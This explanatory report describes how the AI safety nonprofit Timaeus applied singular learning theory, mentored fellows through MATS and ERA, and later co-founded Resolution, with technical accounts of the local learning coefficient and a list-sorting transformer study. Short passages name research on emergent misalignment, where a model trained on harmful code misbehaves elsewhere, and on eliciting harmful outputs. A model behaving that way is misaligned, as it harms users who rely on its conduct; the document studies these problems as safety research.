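# How Timaeus mentored researchers in singular learning theory through MATS and other fellowships

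## Singular learning theory, Timaeus and the fellowships

Timaeus was an AI safety nonprofit that used singular learning theory (SLT), a mathematical theory of how models learn from data, to work out what neural networks have learned and to control what they learn. Its founders announced it in October 2023. In June 2026 its leaders joined researchers from the UK AI Security Institute in founding a larger nonprofit, first named Sequent and now Resolution. Between those dates, Timaeus researchers mentored newcomers through the MATS, ERA and Pivotal fellowships.

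Timaeus could not easily hire for this agenda. SLT, developed by the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe, rests on algebraic geometry, which few machine learning engineers have studied. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, recalled in AXRP's May 2024 podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* that when he took up SLT, the people working on it were mostly Watanabe, his students and a few collaborators. Four months after its launch, Timaeus had six people, and the first need it listed was for senior researchers who could set directions and lead projects.

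### How Timaeus began

Jesse Hoogland, Timaeus's executive director, himself entered AI safety through MATS (ML Alignment and Theory Scholars), a fellowship that pairs early-career researchers with AI safety mentors. He joined in the winter of 2022–23, after earning a master's degree in theoretical physics and co-founding a health-tech company. His mentor was the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, who led a stream (a group of participants under one mentor or team of mentors) on deceptive AI. According to *Jesse Hoogland*, a MATS alumni profile, that winter's cohort had 58 fellows and 17 mentors and spent six weeks online and two months in Berkeley. During this period, Hoogland became interested in how AI systems develop over training.

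He then helped to organise a meeting on SLT and alignment. Lin (2023) announced it in *Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit 2023* as a two-week event from 19 June to 1 July, with live-streamed tutorials in the first week and research talks in the second. A retreat in Amsterdam followed in September, a hackathon in Melbourne in October and a conference in Oxford in November.

The research agenda came from Murfet. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, later one of the three members of Timaeus's core team, had asked him whether SLT was relevant to alignment, and Murfet first said no. He changed his mind after reading more about the alignment problem, and by mid-2023 he had sketched how the theory might describe the growth of structure inside a network, by analogy with developmental biology. Gietelink Oldenziel, Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and some of Murfet's students developed the sketch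 into a research program.

In its launch announcement, Timaeus reported a grant of $142,000. Hubinger was one of the lead funders and also an adviser. Timaeus described a shortage of senior researchers and mentors as the bottleneck in AI safety. Its founders wanted to bring established mathematicians, physicists and biologists into alignment by giving them concrete projects, and they expected the young people already in the field to grow into senior roles. Timaeus planned online demo days where these junior researchers could present their work, and began mentoring through fellowships later.

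### The loss landscape and the local learning coefficient

A network's behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The loss measures how badly the network performs with given parameter values. The loss landscape represents the loss as height and the parameters as map coordinates, so training moves downhill towards lower loss.

In classical statistics, the loss is shaped like a bowl, with one best parameter setting and a worse fit in every direction away from it. In neural networks, many different settings can fit the data equally well. Many networks use units that output zero for a negative input and pass a positive input through unchanged. Doubling the weights going into such a unit and halving the weights coming out leaves the network's function the same, as does swapping two neurons. Parameters in a part of the network that the data never activate can take any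 values without affecting the fit. Statisticians call a model regular if every small change of parameters changes its predictions and no two settings give the same predictions. Other models are singular, and many standard theorems do not hold for them.

According to Murfet, the theory is interesting because degeneracy, the freedom to vary the parameters without changing the loss, differs between solutions. He considers symmetries that hold everywhere in the landscape the boring part. A network may solve its task with nearly all its parameters fixed or with many of them free to vary.

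The local learning coefficient (LLC), written λ, puts a number on this. Take a minimum of the loss and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is within ε of it. As ε shrinks, so does V, and the LLC is the exponent in

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

In some cases V also has a logarithmic factor. If a model has a single parameter w and its loss is w², the settings with loss below ε run from −√ε to √ε, so V is proportional to ε^(1/2) and λ = 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, V is proportional to ε^(1/4) and λ = 1/4. When ε becomes 16 times smaller, the first volume shrinks 4-fold and the second only 2-fold, because the second loss is flatter near its minimum and a larger fraction of the settings stays below the new threshold.

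When a model has many parameters and its loss is a sum of such terms, their contributions to λ add up. Each direction in which the loss rises quadratically adds 1/2, each quartic direction adds 1/4, and a direction that has no effect on the loss adds nothing. A regular model with d parameters therefore has λ = d/2. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) also interprets λ as the number of extra bits needed to specify the parameters each time the tolerated error halves.

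Watanabe's theory concerns Bayesian learning, in which the learner gives every parameter setting a probability and revises it as data arrive. He showed that after n examples the most probable region is, roughly, the one with the smallest value of

n × (loss) + λ × log n.

The first term rewards accuracy and the second penalises complexity, and the balance between them shifts as n grows. In an invented example, solution B has a loss 0.01 lower than solution A, but an LLC higher by 10. At 1,000 examples, B's advantage in accuracy is 10 and the penalty for its extra complexity is about 69, so the learner favours A. The advantage and the penalty are equal at about 9,100 examples, and beyond that the learner favours B. A sudden shift of probability from one solution to another is a phase transition in the Bayesian sense.

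### Estimating the coefficient

Nobody can compute V(ε) directly for a network with millions of parameters. Lau and colleagues proposed an estimate from samples:

λ̂ = nβ × ( E[Lₙ(w)] − Lₙ(w₀) )

Here w₀ stands for the trained parameters and Lₙ(w₀) for their average loss on n examples. E[Lₙ(w)] is the average loss over other settings w, drawn at random from the neighbourhood of w₀ with probability proportional to

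exp( −nβLₙ(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w₀‖² ).

The first part of the exponent favours settings with low loss. The second, of strength γ, makes settings far from w₀ unlikely. Setting β to 1/log n weakens the preference for low loss enough for the draws to include settings with somewhat higher loss. The bracket in the estimator is therefore the average rise in loss when the parameters move away from w₀, and multiplying by nβ converts that rise into units of λ. In the one-parameter examples, when γ is small, the average rise is 1/(2nβ) for a loss of w² and 1/(4nβ) for w⁴, so the estimator gives the correct values of 1/2 and 1/4.

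Lau and colleagues made the draws with stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics, which resembles ordinary training. Each step follows the gradient of the loss on a small batch of data, adds a pull back towards w₀, and adds random noise. A draw takes about as much computation as one training step. Timaeus researchers later used the same kind of sampling for Bayesian influence functions, which estimate how a single training example affects a model's behaviour.

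LLC estimates can be checked against exact values in deep linear networks, which lack the nonlinear units of real ones, and there they are accurate up to 100 million parameters. For language models, Murfet said in 2024 that he had basically no idea whether the absolute values were right, and that he trusted changes in the LLC more than its level. Others have since applied the method to models of 6.9 and 9 billion parameters. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, tested it at about a billion parameters. They found that with the usual tether the draws move each weight by several times its own magnitude and alter the model's predictions, while a tether tight enough to prevent this outweighs the information from the data.

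### Developmental interpretability

Most interpretability research studies networks after training. Researchers in developmental interpretability, the program that grew out of Murfet's sketch, instead study a network throughout training and try to understand its structures from how they form. The program's first hypothesis was that these structures form in stages separated by something like phase transitions. If so, researchers might be able to detect a dangerous capability or value as it formed.

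The founders themselves stated the strongest objection, which was that although phase transitions do happen in training, nobody knew how common they were or whether they mattered for alignment. A large model's loss usually falls smoothly. Murfet guessed that this was because a large model learns many things at once. While one structure is on a plateau, the model is still memorising other things, such as the names of US presidents, so the total loss keeps falling. By February 2024 Timaeus had replaced the term "phase transition" with "developmental stage" for most purposes, because the changes it was finding could take many training steps.

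Those findings came from an early test in transformers, the architecture behind current language models. For *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained one transformer with about 3 million parameters on text and another with about 50,000 on synthetic regression problems. They estimated the LLC throughout training and divided each run wherever the curve briefly levelled off, which gave five stages for each model. They then used separate measurements to look for matching changes. In its first 900 steps, the language model learned which token (a word or piece of a word) tends to follow which, and by step 6,500 it had learned common longer sequences. Over the next two stages, up to step 17,000, it formed an induction circuit, a set of attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) that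 find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever came after it. The researchers found no significant change in the fifth stage and could not explain why the LLC fell during the third. In addition, the definition of the LLC applies at a minimum of the loss, and a network in the middle of training is not at one. The companion post, *Stagewise Development in Neural Networks*, calls this "a slight sleight of hand". The version published in the journal TMLR, *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2025), no longer has "drives" in its title, and its abstract offers "suggestive evidence" of a link.

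### Skalse's criticism

The best-known criticism of SLT within AI safety concerns a different claim, that the theory explains why neural networks generalise. A network with 500,000 parameters can fit 50,000 images of handwritten digits in many ways that would fail on new images, but training usually finds a way that works. Some introductions to SLT suggested that this happens because Bayesian learning favours a low LLC, a low LLC means a simple function, and simple functions generalise. In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Joar Skalse (2023) denied that a low LLC means a simple function. He had worked on generalisation and had attended the Berkeley summit.

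The counterexample in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* is a model with 15 parameters that represents polynomials up to degree four. The constant term is a single parameter, the coefficient of x is a product of two, and so on up to a product of five for x⁴. With one data point, x = 1 and y = 1, the constant function 1 and x⁴ both fit. Skalse argued that the parameters have more room to move around x⁴, so its LLC is lower and the learner favours it over the simpler constant function, which most people would guess. He argued that what a learner favours depends on its prior and on the map from parameters to functions, and that SLT's theorems abstract away from both. He added that the theorems describe the limit of infinite data, where classical theory already accounts for generalisation.

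Murfet was not sure, on a first reading, that the LLCs in this example came out as Skalse said, but he granted that somebody could build such a model. In the comments on *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, he separated two questions. He thought SLT came close to answering the first, how a model with more parameters than data can generalise at all. He thought existing results fell far short of answering the second, why neural networks in particular do so on real data. Skalse replied that this was his criticism and that he "could not have described it better". Murfet also conceded that people at the Berkeley meeting and elsewhere had come to believe that SLT had answered the second question, and that Skalse's complaint about the messaging was fair.

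Patrick Forré of the University of Amsterdam objected that the LLC does depend on the map from parameters to predictions, and that Watanabe had proved that a Bayesian learner's expected generalisation error falls in proportion to λ/n. Both points are correct, but neither is enough to save the explanation. The map determines λ, but no theorem guarantees that a neural network's map will give low values of λ to the functions people would call simple. Skalse himself thought it very likely that low LLC and simplicity go together in neural networks, but he complained that this is an extra assumption.

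The objection about infinite data is harder to answer. Murfet said that only experiments could show whether the formulas work with realistic amounts of data, and reported that they had done well in a toy model. A separate essay, *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, warns that the error from finite data could be enormous in a system with as many dimensions as a neural network, perhaps exponential in the number of parameters.

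Murfet saw the theory's value in understanding phase transitions and emergent structure, which is what Timaeus used it for, and Skalse also expected it to be useful there. Skalse suggested that SLT might explain grokking, in which a network memorises its training data and only much later begins to generalise. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) has since taken up the idea.

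### MATS, ERA and Pivotal

The three programs are similar. MATS lasts 10 to 12 weeks in Berkeley or London. Its fellows get at least an hour a week with a mentor and can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. For summer 2027, MATS offers a stipend of $19,200, a computing budget of $24,000 and free housing. ERA lasts 10 weeks in Cambridge, England. It pays a stipend, covers lodging and travel, and gives each fellow an experienced mentor for their research project. Pivotal lasts 9 weeks in London. Its fellows meet one-to-one each week with an outside mentor, and strong projects can get up to 6 more months of funding. In 2026, Pivotal paid fellows £6,000, or £8,000 if they were senior fellows.

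## The Timaeus stream at MATS and the routes into the organisation

Murfet and Hoogland first took on MATS fellows in the winter of 2023–24, a few months after Timaeus launched, and they were still recruiting for 2026. Two versions of their instructions to applicants are available, written about two years apart. In the second, they wanted applicants with more research experience and offered different projects.

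### Joining the stream in 2023–24 and in 2026

The older version, MATS's *Developmental Interpretability*, is undated but fits the 2023–24 cohort. MATS counts Hoogland among the 16 new mentors of that winter, when the program had 63 fellows and 20 mentors. Supervision was remote because Murfet still worked at the University of Melbourne. Fellows met him as a group once a week on the developmental interpretability Discord server, and met Hoogland and others on their project more often.

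Applicants spent about 10 hours on a small open problem in developmental interpretability and wrote up how far they got. They could pick a problem from Timaeus's list or bring their own, and could copy freely from its example code. Murfet and Hoogland did not expect them to solve it or even to make much progress. The task resembled one that Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, set for his own stream. Applicants to both streams could submit the same work if it was relevant.

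Murfet and Hoogland thought the research would suit mathematicians, physicists, programming language theorists and developmental biologists. But they gave priority to applicants with a software background who knew PyTorch, a standard machine learning library, and could quickly get experiments running on their own. At its launch, Timaeus had talked of bringing established mathematicians and physicists into alignment research. Software skills probably took priority because Murfet and his students could already supply the mathematics, but Timaeus was short of people to test it on trained networks.

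The newer version, MATS's *Dan Murfet, Jesse Hoogland*, belongs to the winter 2026 cohort. MATS's *Neel Nanda stream applications due August 29*, from July 2025, had already listed both men as confirmed mentors for that winter. MATS reused the text almost word for word for summer 2026, with "fellows" in place of "scholars". By then Murfet had left the university and both mentors were in the San Francisco Bay Area. The whole team met both mentors every week, and each fellow also met individually with at least one of them every other week. Most fellows could expect to choose from several projects suggested by the mentors and work on one with two to four other people, led by a mentor.

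Murfet and Hoogland no longer advertised a research task and by default looked for publications as evidence of research ability. Applicants for experimental projects needed research experience in some field and engineering skills at the level of ARENA, a training program in machine learning for AI safety. Those who preferred theory needed research experience in a subject such as mathematics or theoretical physics. Applicants still did not need deep knowledge of SLT, though the mentors asked anyone who passed the first round to read up on it. A publication list is quicker to check than a 10-hour write-up, but capable programmers who have never published have less chance to show what they can do. For summer 2026, MATS also replaced each stream's separate review of applications with a central one, according to *C8 — Where do MATS alumni go?*, an analysis of MATS's selection and alumni data.

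The projects also changed. In 2023–24 the stream centred on the search for phase transitions in training, but by 2026 developmental interpretability was one of five areas. Fellows could also work on circuit discovery, which means finding the structures inside a model that are responsible for how it generalises, or on unlearning, the targeted removal of knowledge. A fourth area was emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on harmful code starts to misbehave in unrelated situations. Fellows would investigate whether SLT could predict what fraction of harmful code is enough to cause this. The fifth was elicitation, which means designing changes to the data that bring out harmful outputs.

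The agenda had thus moved from asking whether developmental stages exist to using SLT's measurements on safety problems, often without following a network throughout training. In its review of 2024, Timaeus said that it could not work directly on safety until it had tested the basic science and made its methods work on larger models. It considered both done, at least for models with billions of parameters, and reported that a few hundred random draws often gave consistent measurements. Consistent measurements can still be wrong. If the draws stray too far from the trained model, as Ji, Wang and Sun later found at about a billion parameters, the resulting error can be much the same in every run. The safety projects on the 2026 list were also still questions for fellows to investigate.

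### Garrett Baker and the 2023–24 cohort

Public sources clearly place only one participant in the stream, Garrett Baker. The evidence is his own CV, which lists January 2024 as the start of his time at MATS under Murfet and Hoogland. He had already been a MATS fellow in the summer of 2022, under the alignment researcher John Wentworth, and had then worked independently for more than a year. Under education, his CV lists textbooks and online courses, including Watanabe's book on SLT and an introductory course by Murfet and others.

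Baker had also chosen the subject before he joined the stream. On the funding site Manifund, he described his independent research project as an attempt to connect SLT with what is known about the loss landscapes of large language models. The Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker, gave him a three-month stipend for MATS. According to Longterm Wiki's *Grant*, the stipend was for using SLT to explain and control how values develop in machine learning systems. The stream gave Baker access to the people who were developing SLT.

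He later joined Timaeus's staff and became the first author of *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues), a paper at ICLR 2026, a leading machine learning conference. The paper developed the susceptibility, which measures how one component of a network responds to a small change in the data. By 2026 the susceptibility was one of the main tools that Murfet and Hoogland offered to fellows.

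The calculation starts from the same kind of random draws as the LLC estimator. Let f be a quantity that depends on one component, such as an attention head. Now mix a little extra computer code into the data, so that the loss L becomes L + hΔL. Here h is the small fraction of added code, and ΔL is the loss on code minus the loss on the original data. The draws now favour slightly different parameters, and the average of f shifts. The susceptibility χ is the rate of this shift, divided by nβ:

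χ = (1/nβ) × dE[f]/dh = −Cov(f, ΔL)

The derivative is taken at h = 0, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise and fall together. The right-hand side uses only draws made with the original data, so nobody has to train a new model on the altered mixture.

In a simple case, the draws vary only one head's weights and f is the loss on the original data. If the loss on code always moves by the same amount as f, ΔL is constant and χ is zero. If the loss on code moves in the same direction but further, χ is negative, and the head matters more for code than for the data as a whole. Baker and colleagues shifted the data towards code from GitHub and towards legal text. They also split each susceptibility into contributions from single tokens, and looked for patterns across many components and datasets that would separate the components by function.

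In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) made even smaller changes, raising the weight of a single token in a single context. They measured how the network's components responded and looked for clusters in the responses. All six authors gave Timaeus as their affiliation. Baker may have started working on susceptibilities at MATS or only after joining the staff. Without evidence either way, this report counts neither paper as a product of the stream.

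*Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, from the same cohort, is easy to mistake for a Timaeus paper because it draws on SLT. MATS lists it among the work of the 2023–24 fellows because Cindy Wu was a co-author, but does not name her stream. Neither Murfet nor Hoogland was a co-author, and the last author was Marius Hobbhahn, the founder of Apollo Research, another AI safety organisation. A second paper by Wu from that winter, on making language models more robust to harmful behaviour, has a different set of co-authors and no connection with SLT.

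The degeneracy paper also uses the theory differently. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues identified three sources of degeneracy in a network. A layer's activations can be linearly dependent, so that some carry no extra information. The gradients that pass back through the layer during training can be linearly dependent too, and several units can switch on for exactly the same inputs. They proposed rewriting a network in a form unaffected by these redundancies, and offered some evidence that its parts would then interact less and be easier to interpret. Their premise, taken from SLT, was that more degenerate solutions are likely to generalise better, which is close to the claim Skalse had criticised. The paper shows that SLT had reached MATS fellows and mentors outside Timaeus, but it is not evidence of what Timaeus's own mentoring produced.

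MATS followed up the cohort as a whole, without separating the streams. Of the 50 fellows who applied for a four-month extension in 2024, 36 received one. About five months after it ended, MATS had career information from 18 of them. Six were doing independent research, four were pursuing PhDs, and three had no job. MATS puts the share at established safety organisations at 6% in one passage and about 17% in another, which would be one person or three. It found no clear case of a fellow who had planned to join a leading AI company and then did so. With so few staff jobs available, it mattered to fellows whether a mentor's organisation could hire them, as Timaeus eventually hired Baker.

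### Students, research assistants and open hiring

Most of the people around Timaeus whose paths are known did not come through MATS. Liam Carroll, for example, was Murfet's student at the University of Melbourne. According to Gradient Institute's *Liam Carroll*, he finished a master's degree in mathematics there in 2021, two years before Timaeus existed, with a thesis on phase transitions in neural networks. He then worked independently on developmental interpretability with a grant from Lightspeed Grants. After that he became a researcher at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, with Timaeus paying part of the cost.

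Carroll's research shows what a student with that training could contribute. He and his colleagues studied small transformers trained to predict the next value from examples of a linear relationship. Such a transformer can memorise the relationships in its training data, or it can learn ridge regression, a general method that also works on new ones. According to Timaeus's summary, models trained on few relationships memorised them, while models trained on many learned the general method. Models trained on an intermediate number learned the general method first and later switched to memorisation.

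This is the trade-off in Watanabe's formula. Memorising gives a lower loss on the training relationships but has a higher LLC, which grows with the number of relationships. A Bayesian learner would therefore start with the general method and switch to memorising once it had enough data to justify the extra complexity. With enough relationships, the extra complexity would outweigh the lower loss, and it would not switch at all. Transformers learn by gradient descent rather than Bayesian inference, so the formula does not strictly predict the switch, but the measured LLCs fit this explanation.

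Timaeus also hired directly. When it launched, it had just finished recruiting its first research assistants, including George Wang and Zach Furman. Both co-authored the later, consolidated version of the paper on the LLC estimator. Wang also worked on the study of developmental stages in transformers, then led a follow-up that estimated a separate LLC for each attention head. Wang and his colleagues used these estimates to observe heads taking on different roles during training, such as matching brackets, and specialising in code or ordinary prose. ICLR selected the paper as a spotlight in 2025. Wang was still at Timaeus in January 2026. A later advertisement, among the posts on Murfet's forum page, was for two more research assistants.

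Timaeus started with four people and about $145,000. By early 2025, it had eight people, expected to grow to as many as 12 soon, and had raised around $2.5 million for the year. At that size, even one fellow staying on noticeably enlarged the staff.

In January 2026, Timaeus advertised contract positions for research engineers and research scientists at $50 to $100 an hour. The contracts depended on particular grants and lasted from six months to a year, about as long as a MATS extension, and Timaeus could not promise to renew them. Applicants did a paid four-hour assessment, then a call and a technical interview. Scientists needed a graduate degree or equivalent and a record of research, while engineers needed a bachelor's degree or equivalent and a strong background in software. As at MATS, applicants did not need to know SLT in depth.

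The advertised work included measuring susceptibilities in models of up to 20 billion parameters. It also included "patterning", which uses susceptibilities to choose data that will make a network form a desired structure or prevent it from forming an unwanted one. One planned use was to stop reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, from scoring an answer higher because of its formatting.

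### From Timaeus to Resolution

Timaeus and the UK AI Security Institute were already working together in early 2025. In one joint project, they investigated whether SLT could distinguish a model that had memorised the answers to a test from one that had learned to solve the problems. In the other, they investigated how far a thief could compress stolen model weights.

The collaboration led to the founding of Sequent in June 2026. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 461*, reported the launch with the founders' warning that "alignment is not on track". Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, leads the research directors. The other founders from the institute were Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, and those from Timaeus were Murfet, Hoogland, van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi. More researchers from both organisations joined them, but the launch announcement does not name them, so it is not clear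 whether Baker was among them.

The founders argued that their approaches complete each other. SLT might show when during training to intervene and what to adjust, but it cannot determine what behaviour to aim for. The institute's team worked on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot easily judge, and its methods might determine that behaviour. The founders also wanted AI systems to do much of the research. They expected this to need more money, engineering and security than a small nonprofit could manage, and planned to have the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years.

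Two weeks after the launch, they changed the name. Irving explained in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform* that a former colleague had started a company called Sequent about a month before they did. The new name refers partly to the resolution of singularities, a technique in algebraic geometry that rewrites a singular shape in a smooth form and that Watanabe used as the basis for SLT.

In July the new organisation announced a $160 million grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, whose chief executive called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026). Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base grant of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. The base grant alone is more than 40 times what Timaeus had for 2025, though it may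 have to last for several years.

Little of this money is likely to go towards training newcomers. Resolution expects to hire experienced researchers at various levels, but does not currently plan to recruit or develop people "still early enough in their research careers to need substantial mentorship". It gave no direct reason for this, but the policy may follow from its founders' view that superintelligence could arrive within a few years, since a newcomer might need much of that time to become an independent researcher. In 2023, by contrast, Timaeus was counting on junior researchers to grow into senior roles.

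The founders warned that recruiting experienced people might worsen the shortage for everyone else and reduce opportunities for those starting out. They called this second effect unwelcome, because healthy sciences depend on contact between generations for new ideas. Their own case for automation makes the problem more serious. They believe that AI systems still lack the best human researchers' judgement about which theorems to prove and which experiments to run, and that people acquire this judgement through long experience and intensive mentorship.

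Most of their proposed remedies would rely on other organisations. They suggested that the field create positions like academic postdocs for younger researchers with their own ideas, and asked for advice on how Resolution should work with such people. They were in talks with groups that focus on training researchers, and promised to encourage funders to support smaller organisations. They also planned to publish openly by default and hoped to share their tools for automated research. At the launch they said only that they might pass on some of their funding to others. The July grant includes a small budget for this, and Resolution plans to spend it on outside alignment research and shared infrastructure. Resolution has not set aside a stated amount for people early in their careers.

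The policy covers whom Resolution recruits and develops. It would not prevent staff from mentoring at MATS, where the program pays the fellows and the mentor gives time. It is uncertain whether they still do. The summer 2026 cohort began in the same month as Sequent. According to MATS's *Summer 2026*, it was to be the largest yet, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. Murfet and Hoogland had advertised a stream for the cohort, but there is no public account of who joined the stream or what they worked on. Murfet's profile, MATS's *Daniel Murfet (Dan)*, was still online in November 2026, but it listed his employer as Timaeus and may have been out of date.

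## The ERA Fellowship project on transformers that sort lists

There is little public record of what fellows in the MATS stream produced, but a project that Hoogland mentored through the ERA Fellowship is much better documented. Its lead researcher later joined Timaeus.

Einar Urdshals held the fellowship. Jasmina Urdshals worked with him on a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, and ERA lent her office space. Rudolf Laine mentored them in the early stages and Hoogland throughout. Einar ran all the experiments, and he and Jasmina interpreted the results together. They wanted to know whether the LLC, SLT's measure of a model's complexity, changes when a network's internal structure changes. They chose a network small enough that they could see that structure directly.

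Their first results appeared in 2024 in a forum post, *Measuring Structure Development in Algorithmic Transformers*. That December they presented a short paper, *Structure Development in List Sorting Transformers*, at a workshop of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. A second NeurIPS workshop accepted it too. The full version, *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (Urdshals and Urdshals, 2025), followed in January. In it they thank the reviewers of TMLR, the journal that published Hoogland's study of developmental stages, so they had evidently submitted it there. TMLR does not appear to have published it, since ML Anthology's list of the journal's 2025 papers does not include it and the preprint's record shows one version and no journal.

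### How the model sorts

The task came from a puzzle that the interpretability researcher Callum McDougall set in October 2023. The model is a transformer with a single layer that contains only attention heads. It receives ten different numbers between 0 and 50 in random order, then a separator, and has to produce the same numbers in ascending order. With three numbers, a full sequence would be 8, 3, 5, separator, 3, 5, 8.

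In a model this small, researchers can write out what an attention head does as two tables, each with a row and a column for every token (here the 51 numbers and the separator).

The query-key (QK) circuit is the table for where a head looks. Each row stands for the current number, and the entries give how strongly the head attends to every other number. The output-value (OV) circuit is the table for what the head writes. Each row stands for a number the head is looking at, and the entries give how much this raises or lowers the score of each possible next number. In terms of the model's weights,

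QK = E · W_Q · W_Kᵀ · Eᵀ  and  OV = E · W_V · W_O · U

E turns each token into a vector of 96 numbers, U turns such a vector into a score for every token, and the four W matrices belong to the head.

Sorting needs only a simple pattern in each table. In the QK circuit, the current number attends to larger numbers, and most strongly to the closest one. In the OV circuit, the diagonal is positive, so the head copies the number it attends to. After writing 3 in the example, the model attends more to 5 than to 8, so it writes 5. Bagiński and Kolly had already found in *One Attention Head Is All You Need for Sorting Fixed-Length Lists* (2023) that one head can do this alone.

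### The fall in the LLC

The one-head model sorted perfectly by about training step 100. Its LLC began to fall around step 1,000, although its accuracy did not change. At the same time, stripes parallel to the diagonal replaced noise in the OV circuit. With stripes, each entry in the circuit's table depends only on the difference between two numbers, which is all that matters for sorting. Einar and Jasmina Urdshals guessed that the stripes were simpler than the noise.

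The reorganisation was easier to see in the two-head model. At first, both heads copied numbers from overlapping parts of the range. As the LLC fell, again from about step 1,000, the heads divided the range into alternating blocks, each copying only the numbers in its own. The researchers later named this vocabulary-splitting. They interpreted the fall in the LLC as a move to a simpler solution, since each head now had fewer numbers to handle.

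They acknowledged in the forum post that they had no conclusive evidence that specialisation caused the fall. The one-head model's LLC also fell, though less, which counts against this explanation because a single head has no other head to divide the range with. Across their other experiments, the size of the fall did not match the degree of specialisation. They also trained a transformer on cumulative sums. Its LLC rose and then levelled off as accuracy reached 100%, and its circuits developed straight into their final form. This fits the idea that the LLC falls when a solution becomes simpler, but it also means small transformers do not always go through such a phase.

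### Changing the model and the data

The researchers then changed one feature of the two-head model at a time, including two standard training aids. Layer normalisation rescales the values inside the network to a common size. Weight decay steadily pulls the weights towards zero, which many researchers think favours simple solutions. The table combines results from the forum post and the 2025 paper.

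| Change | LLC | Heads |
|---|---|---|
| No layer normalisation | Peaked near step 27,000, then fell until about step 60,000 | Divided the range late; accuracy reached about 90% |
| No weight decay | Fell between about steps 2,000 and 10,000 | Divided the range less cleanly, most clearly below 20 |
| Neither | Peaked just before step 400, fell until step 10,000, then rose slightly | Divided part of the range; accuracy reached 100% |
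| Noisy training data | Did not fall | Formed opposite patterns and did not divide the range |
| Numbers up to 200 | Fell much as before | Formed the same number of blocks, but larger |
| Lists of 20 numbers | Fell much as before | Formed more and smaller blocks |
| Three heads | Fell as the heads divided the range | Two divided the range; the third worked against them |
| Four heads | Fell sharply near step 5,000 and slightly at step 100,000 or later | One worked against the others; another came to cover the whole range |

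The run without layer normalisation gives the best argument for using the LLC. The researchers also measured complexity by adding up the ranks of the QK and OV tables, where rank is the number of linearly independent rows in a table. This sum dropped steeply around step 100, when the tables were very regular but the model could not yet sort, so anyone relying on it would have mistaken a useless simple state for a useful one. The LLC fell only much later, as the heads divided the range and the model learned to sort.

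In the run without weight decay, the heads still specialised and the LLC still fell. Urdshals and Urdshals argued from this that networks may tend towards simpler solutions even without pressure to do so. However, removing weight decay does not remove all such pressure, because the optimiser, the procedure that updates the weights, also has some regularising effect.

For the noisy data, they swapped neighbouring numbers in the sorted half of the sequence with a probability of 40% divided by the gap between them. For example, 7 and 8 would swap 40% of the time, and 7 and 11 would swap 10%. Correct sorting was still the best guess, but the heads did not divide the range. The rank measure fell after about 2,400 steps but the LLC did not, so the LLC did not detect a change that was clear in the tables.

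The results with extra heads were less consistent. Two heads divided the range early in the post's four-head run, while three did in the paper's run, where the later changes came tens of thousands of steps after those in the post. Both runs ended with one head covering the whole range. Across three random starting points for the baseline two-head model, the number of blocks varied by at most one, but the researchers did not check the other set-ups systematically.

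### Copy-suppression

The head that worked against the others had a negative diagonal in its OV circuit. It lowered the score of whichever number it attended to, while the other heads raised it. The forum post calls this an "anti-state". The later workshop paper calls it copy-suppression, the name McDougall and colleagues had already given to a similar mechanism in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model.

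In GPT-2, copy-suppression seems to reduce overconfidence. The suppressing heads are in a later layer than the copying heads and can respond to their output. In the sorting model both kinds are in the same layer, so the suppressing head cannot respond to the copying head's output. To find out what the suppressing head was for, the researchers replaced each head's output with its average over the data. Without the suppressing head, the model sorted just as accurately, but its loss rose slightly and its predictions became less certain, so copy-suppression had made this model more confident.

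Urdshals and Urdshals suggested that suppressing heads adjust confidence in whichever direction lowers the loss. GPT-2 is often wrong and benefits from less confidence, while a model that always sorts correctly benefits from more. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence from the sorting model is a small effect in one trained network.

### The gaps between numbers

The 2025 paper's main addition was an explanation of why a model ends up with one arrangement rather than another. The researchers found that this depends largely on the gaps between neighbouring numbers in the sorted lists. They removed lists with wide gaps from the original data, lowering the average gap from 4.7 to 2.2, and trained a new two-head model on the rest. The model at first divided the range between its heads, as before. One head's blocks then shrank until that head switched to copy-suppression, and the other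 head copied every number.

They also varied the spread of the gaps while keeping the average close to 5. When the variance was 6.8 or less, one head did all the sorting and the other was practically switched off. Variances from 7.6 to 10.5 led to copy-suppression, and variances of 10.8 or more led to vocabulary-splitting. They proposed that weight decay shrinks a head that contributes little, and that more varied lists make a second head more useful.

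The average gap and the variance do not determine the outcome by themselves. Lists of 10 numbers with an average gap of 2.2 and a variance of 2.2 led to copy-suppression, while lists of 23 numbers with the same average gap and a variance of 2.3 led to one-head sorting.

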